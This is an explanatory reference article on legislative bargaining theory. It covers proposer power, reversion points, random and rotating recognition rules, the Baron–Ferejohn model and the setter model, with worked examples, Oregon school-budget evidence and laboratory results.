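# Random and rotating proposers in legislative bargaining as a check on proposal power

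## Proposers, voters and the outcome if nothing passes

In legislative bargaining, people with conflicting interests reach a collective decision under formal rules about who may make a proposal and how the group votes on it. Political scientists and economists use the same models to study parliaments, committees, treaty talks and disputes between firms and unions. Much of this work concerns the advantage of the proposer, the member who drafts the text that everyone else can only accept or reject. A group can try to limit this advantage by drawing the proposer at random or by rotating the role in a fixed order. Whether that works depends on the voting rule and on what members expect to happen if they vote no.

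### A committee of three

Ana, Ben and Clara are dividing 100 units of money by majority vote. Ana writes the proposal. She will vote for it herself, so she needs one more vote, from either Ben or Clara. If she offers Ben enough to win his vote, she can leave Clara with nothing. Clara votes no, but the proposal passes two to one.

The voting threshold is the number of members, including the proposer, who must vote yes for a proposal to pass. Here it is 2 of 3, and in general it is q of n. Ana and Ben are a minimal winning coalition, a group just large enough to pass a proposal. Ana has no reason to build a bigger one, because she would have to give up something for Clara's vote, which she doesn't need. With a threshold of 3 of 3, she would have to satisfy both colleagues.

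The share Ben will accept depends on the reversion point, the outcome that takes effect if no proposal passes. Suppose the committee holds a single vote, and if the proposal fails, last year's division of 20 for Ana, 30 for Ben and 50 for Clara stays in force. Ben will accept 30 (the usual convention is that an indifferent member votes yes), while Clara would want 50. Ana, the proposer, therefore offers Ben 30 and keeps 70, leaving Clara with nothing because her vote would require a larger share. If Ben or Clara proposed instead, either would offer Ana 20, since she would accept the smallest share. Ana therefore gets 70 if she proposes and 20 if she only votes. The difference of 50 is her proposal power, which is what a member gains from making the proposal instead of only voting on it.

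If the reversion point is instead zero for everyone, Ben gains nothing by voting no, and Ana can keep all 100 units, or 99 if she wants to give him a reason to vote yes. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, showed that the worse the reversion point, the more the proposer gains. They studied referendums on public spending, where the law sets the reversion point at, for example, zero or the previous year's budget.

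### What a vote costs when there is a second round

Most committees try again after a failed vote. If Ben can reject Ana's draft and wait for another, what she must offer to win his vote depends on who is likely to write the next one.

Recognition is the right to make the next proposal. The term comes from a chair "recognising" a member who wants to speak. The recognition rule determines who gets that right, and it can be a lottery, a fixed order or the chair's own choice. A member's recognition probability is her chance of being the next proposer. Suppose the committee has two rounds and uses an equal lottery, which gives each member a one-in-three chance. If Ana's draft fails, the committee draws again from all three members. If the second draft also fails, everyone gets zero.

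The way to solve such a game is backward induction, which means starting at the last round and working back to the first.

If the proposal in round two fails, everyone gets zero. The member drawn to propose in that round can therefore keep all 100 units, because the others gain nothing by voting no.

Before that draw takes place, each member has a one-in-three chance of 100 and a two-in-three chance of nothing. On average that is 33⅓.

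In round one, Ben compares Ana's offer with this average, but a share received in round two is worth less to him than the same share now. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit received a round later. It can represent the loss from delay itself or the risk that a member loses her seat before the next vote. If δ is 0.9, 33⅓ in round two is worth 30 to Ben now. This is his continuation value, what he expects to get if the current proposal fails and bargaining goes on. He votes yes if Ana offers him at least 30 and no otherwise.

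Clara is in the same position, so Ana would also have to offer her 30 for her vote. Ana needs only one of the two votes, so she gives one colleague 30, keeps 70 and leaves the other with nothing. The proposal passes in the first round.

Class notes on the model, *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016), give the same solution for any odd number of members and include an assumption that the argument needs. If two of three members are sure to vote yes, the third member's vote can't affect the outcome, so she could vote either way. The model assumes she votes as she would if her vote were decisive.

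The proposer keeps less when members are more patient. If δ is 1, so that members lose nothing by waiting, the share Ana must offer Ben rises to 33⅓ and she keeps 66⅔. If δ is 0.5, his share falls to 16⅔ and she keeps 83⅓. The number of votes required matters more. Under unanimity, with δ back at 0.9, Ana has to give each colleague 30 and keeps only 40.

When members have different recognition probabilities, the shares needed to win their votes also differ. In one experiment, Lee and Sethi (2023), in *Recognition probability in legislative bargaining*, gave the members of three-person groups chances of 36, 33 and 31 per cent. In a two-round game without discounting, these percentages are also the members' continuation values out of a budget of 100. A proposer who wants to keep as much as possible should offer a share only to the colleague with the lower chance of proposing next. A higher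 recognition probability therefore makes a member more likely to be left out of other members' proposals.

Backward induction needs a last round, but many real negotiations have no fixed end. Without one, threats to punish members who depart from an agreed division can sustain almost any division, at least among five or more patient members. Researchers therefore usually look for a stationary equilibrium, a set of strategies that are best responses to one another and don't depend on past offers or votes. The standard model, from Baron and Ferejohn's *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989), uses this approach. When each member is equally likely to be chosen as proposer and a majority vote is enough to pass a proposal, the proposer in this model keeps more than half of the total.

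### Closed and open rules

So far the committee has voted on Ana's draft without amending it, which is called a closed rule. Under an open rule, other members can amend the draft before the vote. In the Baron–Ferejohn version, a second member is recognized after Ana proposes her draft, and she can either call for a vote on it or propose a rival draft.

This is a real risk for Ana. Suppose she has offered 30 to Ben and nothing to Clara, and each is equally likely to get the floor next. If Ben gets it and is content with his share, he calls for the vote. If Clara gets it, she will propose her own draft, since she loses nothing by replacing Ana's. Ana can guard against this by paying Clara as well, but the money comes out of her own share.

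Actual legislatures have arrangements between these two. The US House Rules Committee's *Special Rule Types* places structured rules between open and closed ones. Under a structured rule, members may consider only specified amendments. Even the House's closed rule allows amendments, but only those reported by the committee that reported the bill.

### Equal chances and equal shares

A lottery among Ana, Ben and Clara is fair in the sense that it gives each member the same expected share, which is her average share before the proposer is known. If a lottery also picks the first proposer in the two-round game with δ at 0.9, and the proposer tosses a coin to decide which colleague gets 30, each member has a one-in-three chance of proposing and getting 70, a one-in-three chance of getting 30, and a one-in-three chance of getting nothing. Her expected share is therefore 33⅓.

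A member's realised share is what she gets once the proposer is known, and here those shares are 70, 30 and 0. Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2019), in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*, describe the Baron–Ferejohn model the same way, with equal expected payoffs before the draw and sharply skewed ones after it. Kim (2019), in *Recognition without Replacement in Legislative Bargaining*, treats the random draw as a way for a fair-minded chair to start members out equal, and points out that this does not guarantee fairness after the draw.

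A recognition rule can therefore limit a proposer either by giving all members equal prospects before the draw or by reducing what the winner of the draw takes. In the table, every member has an equal chance of proposing first, and only the rule for who may propose in round two varies.

| Who proposes if the first draft fails | Cheapest vote | Realised shares: proposer, partner, third member | Expected share of each member |
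|---|---|---|---|
| The same proposer again | 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 33⅓ |
| Any of the three, by equal draw | 30 | 70, 30, 0 | 33⅓ |
| Either of the other two, by equal draw | 45 | 55, 45, 0 | 33⅓ |
| One particular colleague, known in advance | 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 33⅓ |

The last column stays the same in every row, while the proposer's realised share ranges from 55 to 100. Barring Ana from the second draw weakens her because it gives Ben and Clara each an even chance of getting 100 units, and that chance is worth 45 units today. Kim studies a longer version of this rule, in which a member whose draft fails stays out of the draw until everyone else has had a turn.

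The bottom row is more surprising because the first proposer keeps everything even though the role moves to somebody else. If all three know that Ben will propose next, Ben will demand a large share in return for his vote, but Clara can expect nothing from round two and will accept nothing now. Ali and colleagues use a similar two-round example to show the effect of predictability, meaning how many members can be ruled out as the next proposer before the current vote. A fixed rotation is predictable by design, but a random draw is not unless someone learns the result early.

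An equal draw does not secure equal expected shares by itself, because the shares also depend on the coin toss that decides whose vote the proposer seeks. In the two-round game, Ana must offer Ben or Clara the same amount for a vote, so she loses nothing by always choosing Ben. If Clara always chose Ben too, and Ben always chose Ana, Ben's expected share would rise to 43⅓ and Clara's would fall to 23⅓, although all three had the same chance of proposing.

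### Changing the proposer during a negotiation, or between decisions

Every row of the table describes a change of proposer within one negotiation, after a draft has failed. In these examples the change never happens, because the first draft passes. The rule still affects how much Ben must be offered for his vote, because he accepts or refuses the first draft according to what he expects to get in round two.

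A committee that meets every year can also change its proposer between decisions. Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara have a new 100 units to divide each year, hold a single vote with a reversion point of zero, and treat each year separately. The proposer takes everything each year. If the role rotates, each member has received 100 units after three years, even though every yearly division was as unequal as possible.

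With a random draw each year, the expected totals are the same as under rotation, but the actual totals probably are not. Of the 27 equally likely sequences of proposers over three years, only 6 give each member exactly one turn. In another 18, one member proposes twice and another never does, and in the remaining 3 the same member proposes every time. The chance that at least one member gets nothing in three years is therefore 78 per cent. The proportions even out over many years, but a member who serves a short term may leave before they do.

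Rotation shares out turns across decisions better than a lottery does, but in the two-round example it restrains the proposer less within a single decision. A committee can combine the two methods. It could let Ana write this year's first draft and Ben next year's, and draw lots for a second draft whenever the first fails. Ana would then keep 70 units in her year instead of 100, and everyone would still get a turn.

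This arithmetic assumes that one year's vote does not affect the next, which is doubtful when the same people keep meeting, because they can reward and punish each other. In some committees, each proposal that passes also becomes the outcome if nothing passes in the next round, a procedure known as an evolving default. The survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) therefore treats ad hoc committees, which make one decision and dissolve, separately from standing committees, which decide repeatedly. In one experiment on standing committees, Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman compared drawing a proposer afresh for every decision with letting a proposer stay on as long as a majority supported her. Long-run payoffs were less equal when proposers could stay on.

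The rest of this reference is about whether drawing the proposer at random, or rotating the role, reduces the gap between members' expected shares before anyone knows who will propose, or the gap between their realised shares after someone has proposed.

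## What a single proposer can get from a vote

The simplest case is one vote on one number, such as the size of a school budget. All voters get the same budget, so the proposer can't win votes by offering some voters more than others. Romer and Rosenthal called this proposer the setter, short for agenda setter. Their setter wants the largest budget voters will approve. They had in mind someone like a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that more spending on schools is good for the community.

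### The setter model

Each voter has an ideal budget and likes a budget less the further it is from that ideal. The median voter is the one in the middle when voters are ordered by their ideals. If anyone could make a rival proposal, majority voting would lead to the median voter's ideal, because it beats every other budget in a head-to-head vote. In the setter model, voters can choose only between the setter's figure and the reversion point. The median voter can't hold out for her own ideal because nobody will propose it.

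Suppose the median voter's ideal budget, m, is 50 and the reversion point, r, is 20. Assume for simplicity that voters dislike a budget that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. The reversion point is 30 below the median voter's ideal, so she will accept a budget up to 30 above it, which is 80. In general, the most she will accept is m + (m − r), or 2m − r.

A proposal of 80 also wins a majority. Voters with ideals above 50, the midpoint between 20 and 80, are closer to 80. The median voter is indifferent and votes yes, along with everyone who wants to spend more than she does. If the setter asked for 82, the midpoint would rise to 51 and the median voter would vote no.

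With a reversion of 40, the same setter can get only 60. Each unit added to the reversion lowers the approved budget by one unit until the two meet at 50. If the reversion is above 50, the setter's best option is to leave it in force, since a majority would reject any increase.

The formula 2m − r holds only for symmetric preferences like these. Romer and Rosenthal proved more generally that lowering the reversion never lowers the approved budget, as long as the reversion is below the median ideal and the tax structure stays the same. In their example, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive the replacement that voters will approve, although a standard cost–benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge in each case. The condition of the old bridge also affects which voter is decisive, and that voter is not always the median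 one.

Romer and Rosenthal concluded that a budget reform Congress was considering at the time could help some agencies get bigger budgets. Its supporters wanted to review federal programmes from a base of zero at least every five years to get rid of wasteful ones. But if an agency controls the proposal and most legislators strongly oppose ending its programme, they will accept a bigger budget than they otherwise would if the alternative is no funding.

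### Drawing the setter at random

A committee could try to restrain high-spending setters by choosing the setter by lot. Suppose it has three members, whose ideal budgets are 10, 50 and 90, and each is equally likely to make the only proposal. With a reversion of 20, the member who wants 90 can get 80. The member who wants 50 gets 50, because the high spender prefers that to 20. The member who wants 10 can't get a majority for anything below 20, so the reversion stays in force. The table gives the outcomes for this and three other reversion points.

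| Reversion point | Outcome if the member with ideal 10 proposes | If the member with ideal 50 proposes | If the member with ideal 90 proposes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The average outcome of the draw is 50 in every row, but the range of outcomes depends on the reversion. When the reversion is zero, each of the three members can get exactly what they want by proposing, while a reversion of 50 leads to the same outcome whoever proposes.

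The median member prefers a certain budget of 50 to a lottery over proposers that averages 50. With a reversion of 20, two of the three possible proposers leave her with a budget 30 units from her ideal, which is no better for her than if nothing had passed. The budget is on average 20 units from her ideal, compared with 30 if the high spender always proposed. Raising the reversion to 40 would help her more than the lottery does, because even a permanent high-spending proposer could then get only 60, 10 units from her ideal.

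The average is also 50 only because the outcomes under the two outer members are equally far from 50 in every row. If the high spender's ideal were 60 instead of 90, the outcomes at a reversion of 20 would be 20, 50 and 60, and the average would drop to 43⅓.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school districts came close to the conditions of the setter model. State law set how much property tax each district could raise without a vote. The amount depended on what the district had spent in 1916 and grew by 6 per cent a year, so some districts had a comfortable reversion and many had none. A district that wanted more had to ask its voters every year. Some districts closed their schools for months after failed votes.

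Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied budget votes in 111 districts for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Districts with a reversion just below that level proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher than those of districts just above it, as one would expect if the threat of closure made voters more willing to pay.

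Above $211, however, a reversion 10 per cent higher went with a proposal about 1.8 per cent higher, whereas the simple formula, 2m − r, implies a lower one. The theory makes no clear prediction in this range when setters are unsure who will vote. The Oregon figures are therefore better evidence that setters gained from the threat of closed schools than that every extra dollar of reversion restrained them.

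Voters also seem to have misjudged the reversion. It included state aid, which averaged $229 per student, but Ladha and colleagues found that voters behaved as if this aid did not exist. If they had counted it, nearly all the districts would have been above the closure threshold. Part of the setters' advantage thus came from voters' mistaken beliefs about what would happen after a no vote.

Setters made mistakes too. A setter who knows exactly what voters want should never lose, yet voters in 42 of the 111 districts rejected the first proposal, and those districts had to hold another vote. By the study's estimates, asking for $50 too much per student in an average district would cut the yes vote from 53.5 per cent to 44.6 per cent.

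Stevens and Mason (1996) reached a similar conclusion about Oregon a decade later in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*. They studied districts that held votes between 1981 and 1986 and found that large ones used low reversions and the implied threat of closure to get more spending than voters wanted. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1992), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, studied 544 districts in New York and also found that large ones behaved more like budget maximisers, while proposals in small ones were closer to what the median voter wanted.

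All these studies compare districts with one another, and a district with a low reversion may differ from its neighbours in other ways. A change in Oregon's law allowed a better test. In May 1987 voters approved a "safety net" by 56 to 44 per cent, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*. It let a district whose voters rejected its proposal keep levying the last amount they had approved.

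Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?* (2017), used this change to test the setter model. Before 1987 the reversion was often zero or very low. From 1987 through 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. They found that the safety net greatly weakened setters' ability to use the reversion as a threat to win approval for relatively large budgets. This is the most direct evidence from Oregon, because the rule changed while the setters kept their monopoly on proposals. But a before-and-after comparison can also pick up other changes, such as a shift in the local economy.

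Failed votes had closed Oregon schools nine times since 1976, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987). In the first autumn of the safety net, the new reversion, 37 of the state's 304 districts relied on it to stay open. Voters in Hillsboro rejected a $2.5 million levy, and the district cut 50 teachers and dropped school sports. Some critics called the measure a "safety noose". Because the safety net did not rise with costs, a no vote still harmed schools, and setters kept some of their leverage. Two years later, 100 of the state's 303 districts still had no permanent tax base and had to put a levy to the voters every year, Education Week (1989) reported.

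### Dividing money among members with unequal fallbacks

A proposer who divides a sum of money, unlike a school superintendent, can pay for some votes and ignore the rest. In a single round, the cheapest votes are those of the members who would receive the least if nothing passed.

In the first example, where Ana, Ben and Clara had fallbacks of 20, 30 and 50, Ana could keep 70 by paying Ben, and either of the others could keep 80 by paying Ana. If an equal lottery chooses the proposer, Ana and Ben each have an expected share of 36⅔, but Clara has only 26⅔ despite having the best fallback. Under unanimity the proposer would have to satisfy her, and all three would get exactly their fallback payoffs, because those already add up to 100.

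The member with the worst fallback doesn't necessarily have the largest expected share. If the three fallbacks were 0, 20 and 40, the other two members would both seek the vote of the member with 0 but would offer her nothing for it. Her expected share would be 26⅔, compared with 40 for the member with the middle fallback and 33⅓ for the member with the best.

In *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) model bargaining in which a lottery with equal odds picks each proposer. If a vote fails, either the lottery is held again or bargaining breaks down and everyone gets her fallback payoff.

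In one of their examples, two members, here called Ana and Ben, have a fallback of 0, and the third, Clara, has a fallback of 50. The chance of another round is two in three. Under majority rule, a proposer must offer 25 to win Ana's or Ben's vote and 33⅓ to win Clara's. One can check this by working out what each proposer would do given those amounts.

Ana would offer Ben 25 and keep 75, and Ben would offer Ana the same. Clara would choose one of them by coin toss, offer that person 25 and keep 75. Clara therefore gets 75 one time in three and nothing otherwise, so her expected share is 25. If a proposal fails, she has a two-in-three chance of a new draw worth 25 to her and a one-in-three chance of her fallback of 50. That averages 33⅓, which is the least she would accept for her vote.

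Ana gets 75 if she proposes, 25 if Ben proposes, and 25 half the time if Clara proposes, so her expected share is 37½. After a failed proposal, she has a two-in-three chance of a new draw, worth 37½ to her, and a one-in-three chance of nothing, so her expected share is then 25. Ben is in the same position.

Under majority rule, Ana and Ben seek each other's votes instead of Clara's, because her good fallback lets her demand more. Under unanimity they need her vote too, and each member expects their own fallback plus an equal share of the 50 units that agreement adds. That gives Ana and Ben 16⅔ each and Clara 66⅔. Clara expects only 25 under majority rule, even though the lottery is equally fair in both cases.

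The prospect of another draw restrains the proposer, as it does in the two-round game. If there were only one round under majority rule with these fallbacks, any of the three could, as proposer, keep all 100 units instead of 75.

Miller and colleagues proved that part of this result holds generally. When passage requires less than unanimity and the first proposal passes, the member with the highest fallback never has the highest expected share. Members may even vote for a proposal that leaves them worse off than a breakdown would, because if it fails, the next proposer may leave them out.

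### Unequal fallbacks in the laboratory

Miller and colleagues tested these predictions with 240 students in Bilbao. Groups of three divided 100 tokens, with a one-in-three chance of breakdown after each failed vote. Half the sessions used majority rule and half used unanimity. Each student played 30 games, ten with each of three sets of fallback payoffs: 20, 20 and 20; 0, 20 and 40; and 0, 0 and 60. Each set added up to 60, so an agreement was always worth 40 tokens more to the group than a breakdown. The table shows the average payoffs in the games with unequal fallbacks, with members always listed in the same order.

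| Voting rule | Fallback payoffs | Predicted average payoffs | Observed average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0, 20, 40 | 43, 34, 24 | 32.5, 32.4, 30.4 |
| Majority | 0, 0, 60 | 38, 38, 25 | 33.1, 33.1, 28.5 |
| Unanimity | 0, 20, 40 | 13, 33, 53 | 12.5, 27.0, 44.2 |
| Unanimity | 0, 0, 60 | 13, 13, 73 | 12.3, 12.3, 58.7 |

Under unanimity, a good fallback clearly helped the member who had it. Under majority rule, the member with the best fallback did slightly worse than the others, but the difference was statistically significant only when her fallback was 60.

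The students did exclude the member with the best fallback much as the theory predicts. In the majority games with unequal fallbacks, 65 per cent of proposals gave a share to only one other member. When the two possible partners had different fallbacks, 85 per cent of such proposals went to the one with the lower fallback. Exclusion hurt her less than predicted, partly because about a third of proposals gave something to everybody. Breakdowns also helped her, since she then collected her fallback. Among games that ended in agreement, her disadvantage was also significant with fallbacks of 0, 20 and 40.

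Unanimity protected her, but it made proposals more likely to fail when members had unequal fallbacks. In these groups, only 34 per cent of first proposals passed under unanimity, compared with 78 per cent under majority rule. Members with a fallback of 60 tokens were offered an average of 51 under unanimity, less than they would get if bargaining broke down. Because of the failed votes, these groups earned about 84 of the 100 tokens under unanimity, compared with 95 under majority rule.

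An earlier experiment suggests that people see a fallback as something its owner is entitled to, as well as a bargaining threat. Diermeier and Gailmard (2006), in *Self-Interest, Inequality, and Entitlement in Majoritarian Decision-Making*, used a single round under majority rule, in which a proposer's own fallback should not affect what she offers. Proposers with higher fallbacks still demanded more, and the other members were more willing to accept such demands. Neither self-interest nor a dislike of inequality fully explained the results.

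Members may therefore have reason to exaggerate what they would get without an agreement, but only under some voting rules. Miller and colleagues suggest that looking tough can help under unanimity, because the proposer needs every vote. Under majority rule, a member who persuades the others that she would demand a large share for her vote gives them a reason to seek someone else's.

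## Choosing the proposer at random under majority rule

In the Baron–Ferejohn model, everyone gets zero until a proposal passes, so no member has a better fallback than the others. After a failed vote, the committee draws a new proposer from all its members and tries again, with no limit on the number of rounds. The share Ana must offer a colleague for a vote therefore depends only on what that colleague expects to get from later draws.

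### The price of a vote with no last round

A committee of n members, where n is odd, divides a total of 1, so each share is a fraction of the total. Each member has a 1/n chance of proposing in any round, and a majority can pass a proposal under a closed rule.

Baron and Ferejohn looked for a stationary equilibrium of this game, in which members ignore past offers and votes. The committee is then in the same position at the start of every round, so a member's expected share is the same each time. Suppose every proposal passes and proposers choose their partners by lot. All members then have the same expected share, and these n shares add up to 1, so each is 1/n.

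A member who helps to defeat the current proposal can expect 1/n a round later, which is worth δ/n now. She votes yes if she gets at least that much. The proposer needs (n − 1)/2 votes besides her own. She gives δ/n to that many colleagues, leaves the rest with nothing, and keeps

1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n).

The argument assumed an expected share of 1/n, so one has to check that these strategies produce it. A member proposes with probability 1/n. Somebody else proposes with probability (n − 1)/n and picks half of the other members, so her chance of being a paid partner is (n − 1)/(2n). Her expected share is

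(1/n) × [1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n)] + [(n − 1)/(2n)] × (δ/n) = 1/n,

because the two terms that contain δ cancel. The proposer can't do better either. A smaller offer would fail and leave her with prospects worth δ/n, and a larger one would give money away for votes she already has.

The two-round game gives the same shares, because the last round is a lottery for the whole sum, which is also worth 1/n to each member.

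With 100 units to divide, the formula gives these shares:

| Members | Votes the proposer must win | Price of each vote, δ = 1 | Proposer keeps, δ = 1 | Proposer keeps, δ = 0.9 | Members who get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 33⅓ | 66⅔ | 70 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 60 | 64 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 | 11.1 | 55.6 | 60 | 4 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.99 | 50.5 | 55.4 | 50 |

When members are fully patient, the proposer keeps her own equal share plus the equal shares of everyone she leaves out. In a committee of five dividing 100, she leaves out two members and keeps 60. As the committee grows, the fraction she leaves out rises toward one half, and her share falls toward one half of the total but never below it.

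The proposer's share shrinks as the committee grows, but her proposal power, the difference between her share and what a member who only votes can expect, stays the same. A member who only votes has an even chance of being a partner, so her expected share is δ/(2n). The proposer gets 1 − δ/2 more than this, whatever the size of n. With patient members (δ = 1), the difference is 50 of 100 units in a committee of three or of 101.

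In the larger committee, however, a member may wait a very long time to propose. About half of her expected share depends on being the proposer, which has a chance of less than 1 per cent. If she is never drawn while she serves, she averages half an equal share.

### Compared with a permanent proposer

Suppose instead that Ana makes every proposal and must offer a colleague some amount x for his vote. If he refuses, he can expect at most x in the next round, which is worth only δx to him now, so he would accept δx. But if δx is enough to win his vote, the same reasoning implies that he would accept even less, and so on down to zero. Ana therefore keeps all 100 units, however patient her colleagues are, as long as they value a unit later less than a unit now.

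Replacing a permanent proposer with an equal draw in every round reduces the proposer's share from 100 percent to 66⅔ percent in a committee of three patient members, and to just over 50 percent in a large one. The proposer's realised share falls because someone else may propose next. Drawing in every round also gives all members the same expected share, but so would a single equal draw to choose a permanent proposer.

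That possibility matters less to impatient members. If δ is 0.5, the proposer in a committee of 101 keeps about 75 of the 100 units. If members care only about the current round, she keeps all 100, as a permanent proposer would.

### Why a partner settles for so little

In the patient committee of three, Ben votes for a proposal that gives Ana twice as much as him. He and Clara are a majority and could in principle reject it and take 50 each, but neither can hold the other to that deal. If Ben votes no and the draw picks Clara, she has no reason to give him 50 when he or Ana would accept 33⅓. She might also choose Ana and leave him with nothing.

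Ben will accept as little as 33⅓ in good part because he risks being left out of the next proposal. If he refuses Ana's offer, he has a one-in-three chance of proposing and keeping 66⅔, a one-in-three chance of being offered 33⅓ again, and a one-in-three chance of getting nothing, which averages 33⅓. If every other proposer were certain to offer him 33⅓, refusing would be worth 44.4.

Holding out for more doesn't help Ben. If he announces that he will accept nothing below 40 while the others still accept 33⅓, Ana and Clara will buy each other's votes, and he will get money only when he proposes. A one-in-three chance of 66⅔ is worth 22.2, so if Ana did offer him 35, he would do better to accept it.

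The calculation assumes that members care only about average amounts. The more they dislike risk, the smaller the share they will accept for their votes, because the current offer is certain and the next draw is a gamble, so random selection restrains the proposer less. Suppose each member values a share at its square root, so that 100 units are worth only twice as much as 25. With δ still at 1, the share needed to win a vote falls from 33⅓ to 20, and the proposer keeps 80. The square roots of 80, 20 and 0 average about 4.47, which is the square root of 20, so a partner is indifferent between 20 now and another draw.

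### Only one set of expected shares

In the two-round game, Ben's expected share could rise above Clara's if proposers always favoured him, but this cannot last in the game without a final round. If Ana and Clara both always chose Ben, he would expect more from the next round than Clara would, so Ana would have to offer him more for his vote. She would then keep more by choosing Clara instead.

Eraslan (2002), in *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn model*, proved that stationary equilibrium payoffs are unique for every voting threshold short of unanimity, even if members differ in patience and in their chances of proposing. When members are equal in both respects, every stationary equilibrium therefore gives them equal expected shares. Kalandrakis (2014), in *Computation of equilibrium values in the Baron and Ferejohn bargaining model*, confirmed the result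 with a different method, which can also be used to calculate the payoffs exactly by solving a small number of linear equations. Eraslan extended the uniqueness result to members who dislike risk in *Uniqueness of Stationary Equilibrium Payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn Model with Risk Averse Players*.

Different choices of partner can lead to the same unique payoffs. Ana could always choose Ben, Ben could always choose Clara, and Clara could always choose Ana. Each member would still be a partner one time in three, just as if every proposer tossed a coin to choose a partner.

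### If members remember

Uniqueness holds only among stationary equilibria. An example with five members shows how threats of punishment can sustain other divisions.

Suppose the committee also includes Dan and Eve, and δ is 0.9. All five expect an equal division of 20 each, and they expect to punish anyone who proposes something else. If Ana tries to keep 60 and offers Ben and Clara 20 each, her colleagues vote no, because they expect the next proposer to give Ana nothing and the other four 25 each, which is worth 22.5 to them now. If she offers Ben and Clara 30 each instead, the next proposal can promise Ben 40 and Dan and Eve 30 each, which is enough for a majority against her. A member who fails to propose the punishment becomes the next target. Ana therefore does best to propose 20 each, and she gains nothing from being the proposer.

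The same threats could also support a division that gives everything to Ana, or everything to Eve. Baron and Ferejohn proved that any division can be an equilibrium outcome if n is at least 5 and δ lies between (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)) and 1. This means δ must exceed 0.875 with five members, but only 0.515 with 101. With three members, the formula would require a δ above 1.25, which is impossible. Ana then needs only one colleague's vote, and she can offer him so much that no promise about the next round is worth more.

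Osborne (2025), in *Bargaining*, shows that even with secret ballots, where members see whether a proposal passed but not who voted for it, any division of a fixed sum can be an equilibrium outcome if members are patient.

There are reasons to doubt these punishments. The class notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* point out that they require every member to know the whole history of the negotiation. If δ stands for the chance of re-election, some members will be new and won't know it. A member may also be indifferent between carrying out a punishment and dropping it. Kalandrakis (2004), in *Proposal Rights and Political Power*, defends stationary strategies as the simplest available, whether one measures simplicity by the length of the instructions a member has to follow or by how much of the past she has to remember.

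Cho and Duggan (2007), in *Bargaining Foundations of the Median Voter Theorem*, note that long-standing institutions may well develop norms that depend on history. Stationarity is therefore easier to accept for an ad hoc committee of strangers than for a legislature whose members have worked together for twenty years. In such a legislature, a norm of equal division could restrain a proposer much more than the random draw does, while a norm of deference to senior members could weaken that restraint.

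Members who learn that they have ten rounds left may also reach a different division than they would with no deadline. Ali and colleagues, citing work by Norman, point out that for most combinations of patience and recognition probabilities, the outcomes of games with a very distant deadline do not approach the stationary equilibrium of the game without one.

### A fixed sum and known preferences

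The model also assumes that the committee divides the same 100 units whenever it agrees. Cho and Duggan report, citing work by Eraslan and Merlo, that Eraslan's uniqueness result no longer holds in general if the sum changes at random from one round to the next. A changing sum would complicate the bargaining because members would vote no partly on the chance that the sum may grow, a reason unrelated to who proposes next.

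Another assumption is that Ana knows the smallest share each member will accept in return for a vote. Suppose she isn't sure whether Ben will accept 30 or insist on 40, and that a failed vote would leave her with prospects worth 30. If she offers 40, she keeps 60 for certain. If she offers 30, she keeps 70 if he accepts and is left with 30 if he refuses. The lower offer is better for her if she thinks he is more than 75% likely to accept it. Uncertainty can therefore lead her to offer Ben more than he would have accepted, or it can make proposals fail that would have passed if she had known his minimum, as happened to many school budgets in Oregon.

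People may also care about more than their own payoff. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) reports experiments in which first proposers received, on average, more than 40 per cent of the total, well below the predicted share. The formula is best read as a benchmark for what self-interested members with no shared history would do.

### Choosing a point on a line

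Repeated random draws work differently when the committee chooses a single number, such as the size of a budget. When members divide a fixed sum of money by majority rule, some majority can always gain from a different division at the expense of the rest. Among three members, shares of 50, 50 and 0 beat an equal split by two votes to one, and shares of 0, 60 and 40 then beat 50, 50 and 0. The core, which is the set of outcomes that no majority would replace with another, is therefore empty. When the committee chooses a single number and members have preferences like those in the setter model, the core contains the median member's ideal.

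In the earlier example, the committee members' ideal budgets are 10, 50 and 90, and the current budget is 20. If the proposer is drawn only once, the member who wants 90 could get a budget of 80.

Now let the committee draw a new proposer after each failed vote, while the budget of 20 stays in force. Assume that a member's loss is the square of the distance between the budget and her ideal, so each further step away hurts more than the one before. Let d be the greatest distance from 50 that the median member will accept. If she votes no, she has to live with a budget 30 away from her ideal for one more round. After that she has a one-in-three chance of proposing 50 herself, and a two-in-three chance of facing another proposal at distance d. She is indifferent when

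d² = (1 − δ) × 30² + δ × (2/3) × d².

With δ at 0.9, this becomes 0.4 × d² = 90, so d is 15. The member who wants 90 can get no higher than 65, and the member who wants 10 can get no lower than 35. With squared losses, at least one other member always agrees with the median member, so no proposal can pass without her approval. The table shows how the outcomes change with patience.

| δ | Budget if the member who wants 90 always proposes | Budget under an equal draw, if the proposer's ideal is 10, 50 or 90 |
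|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20, 50, 80 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 24, 50, 76 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 35, 50, 65 |
| 0.99 | 80 | 45, 50, 55 |

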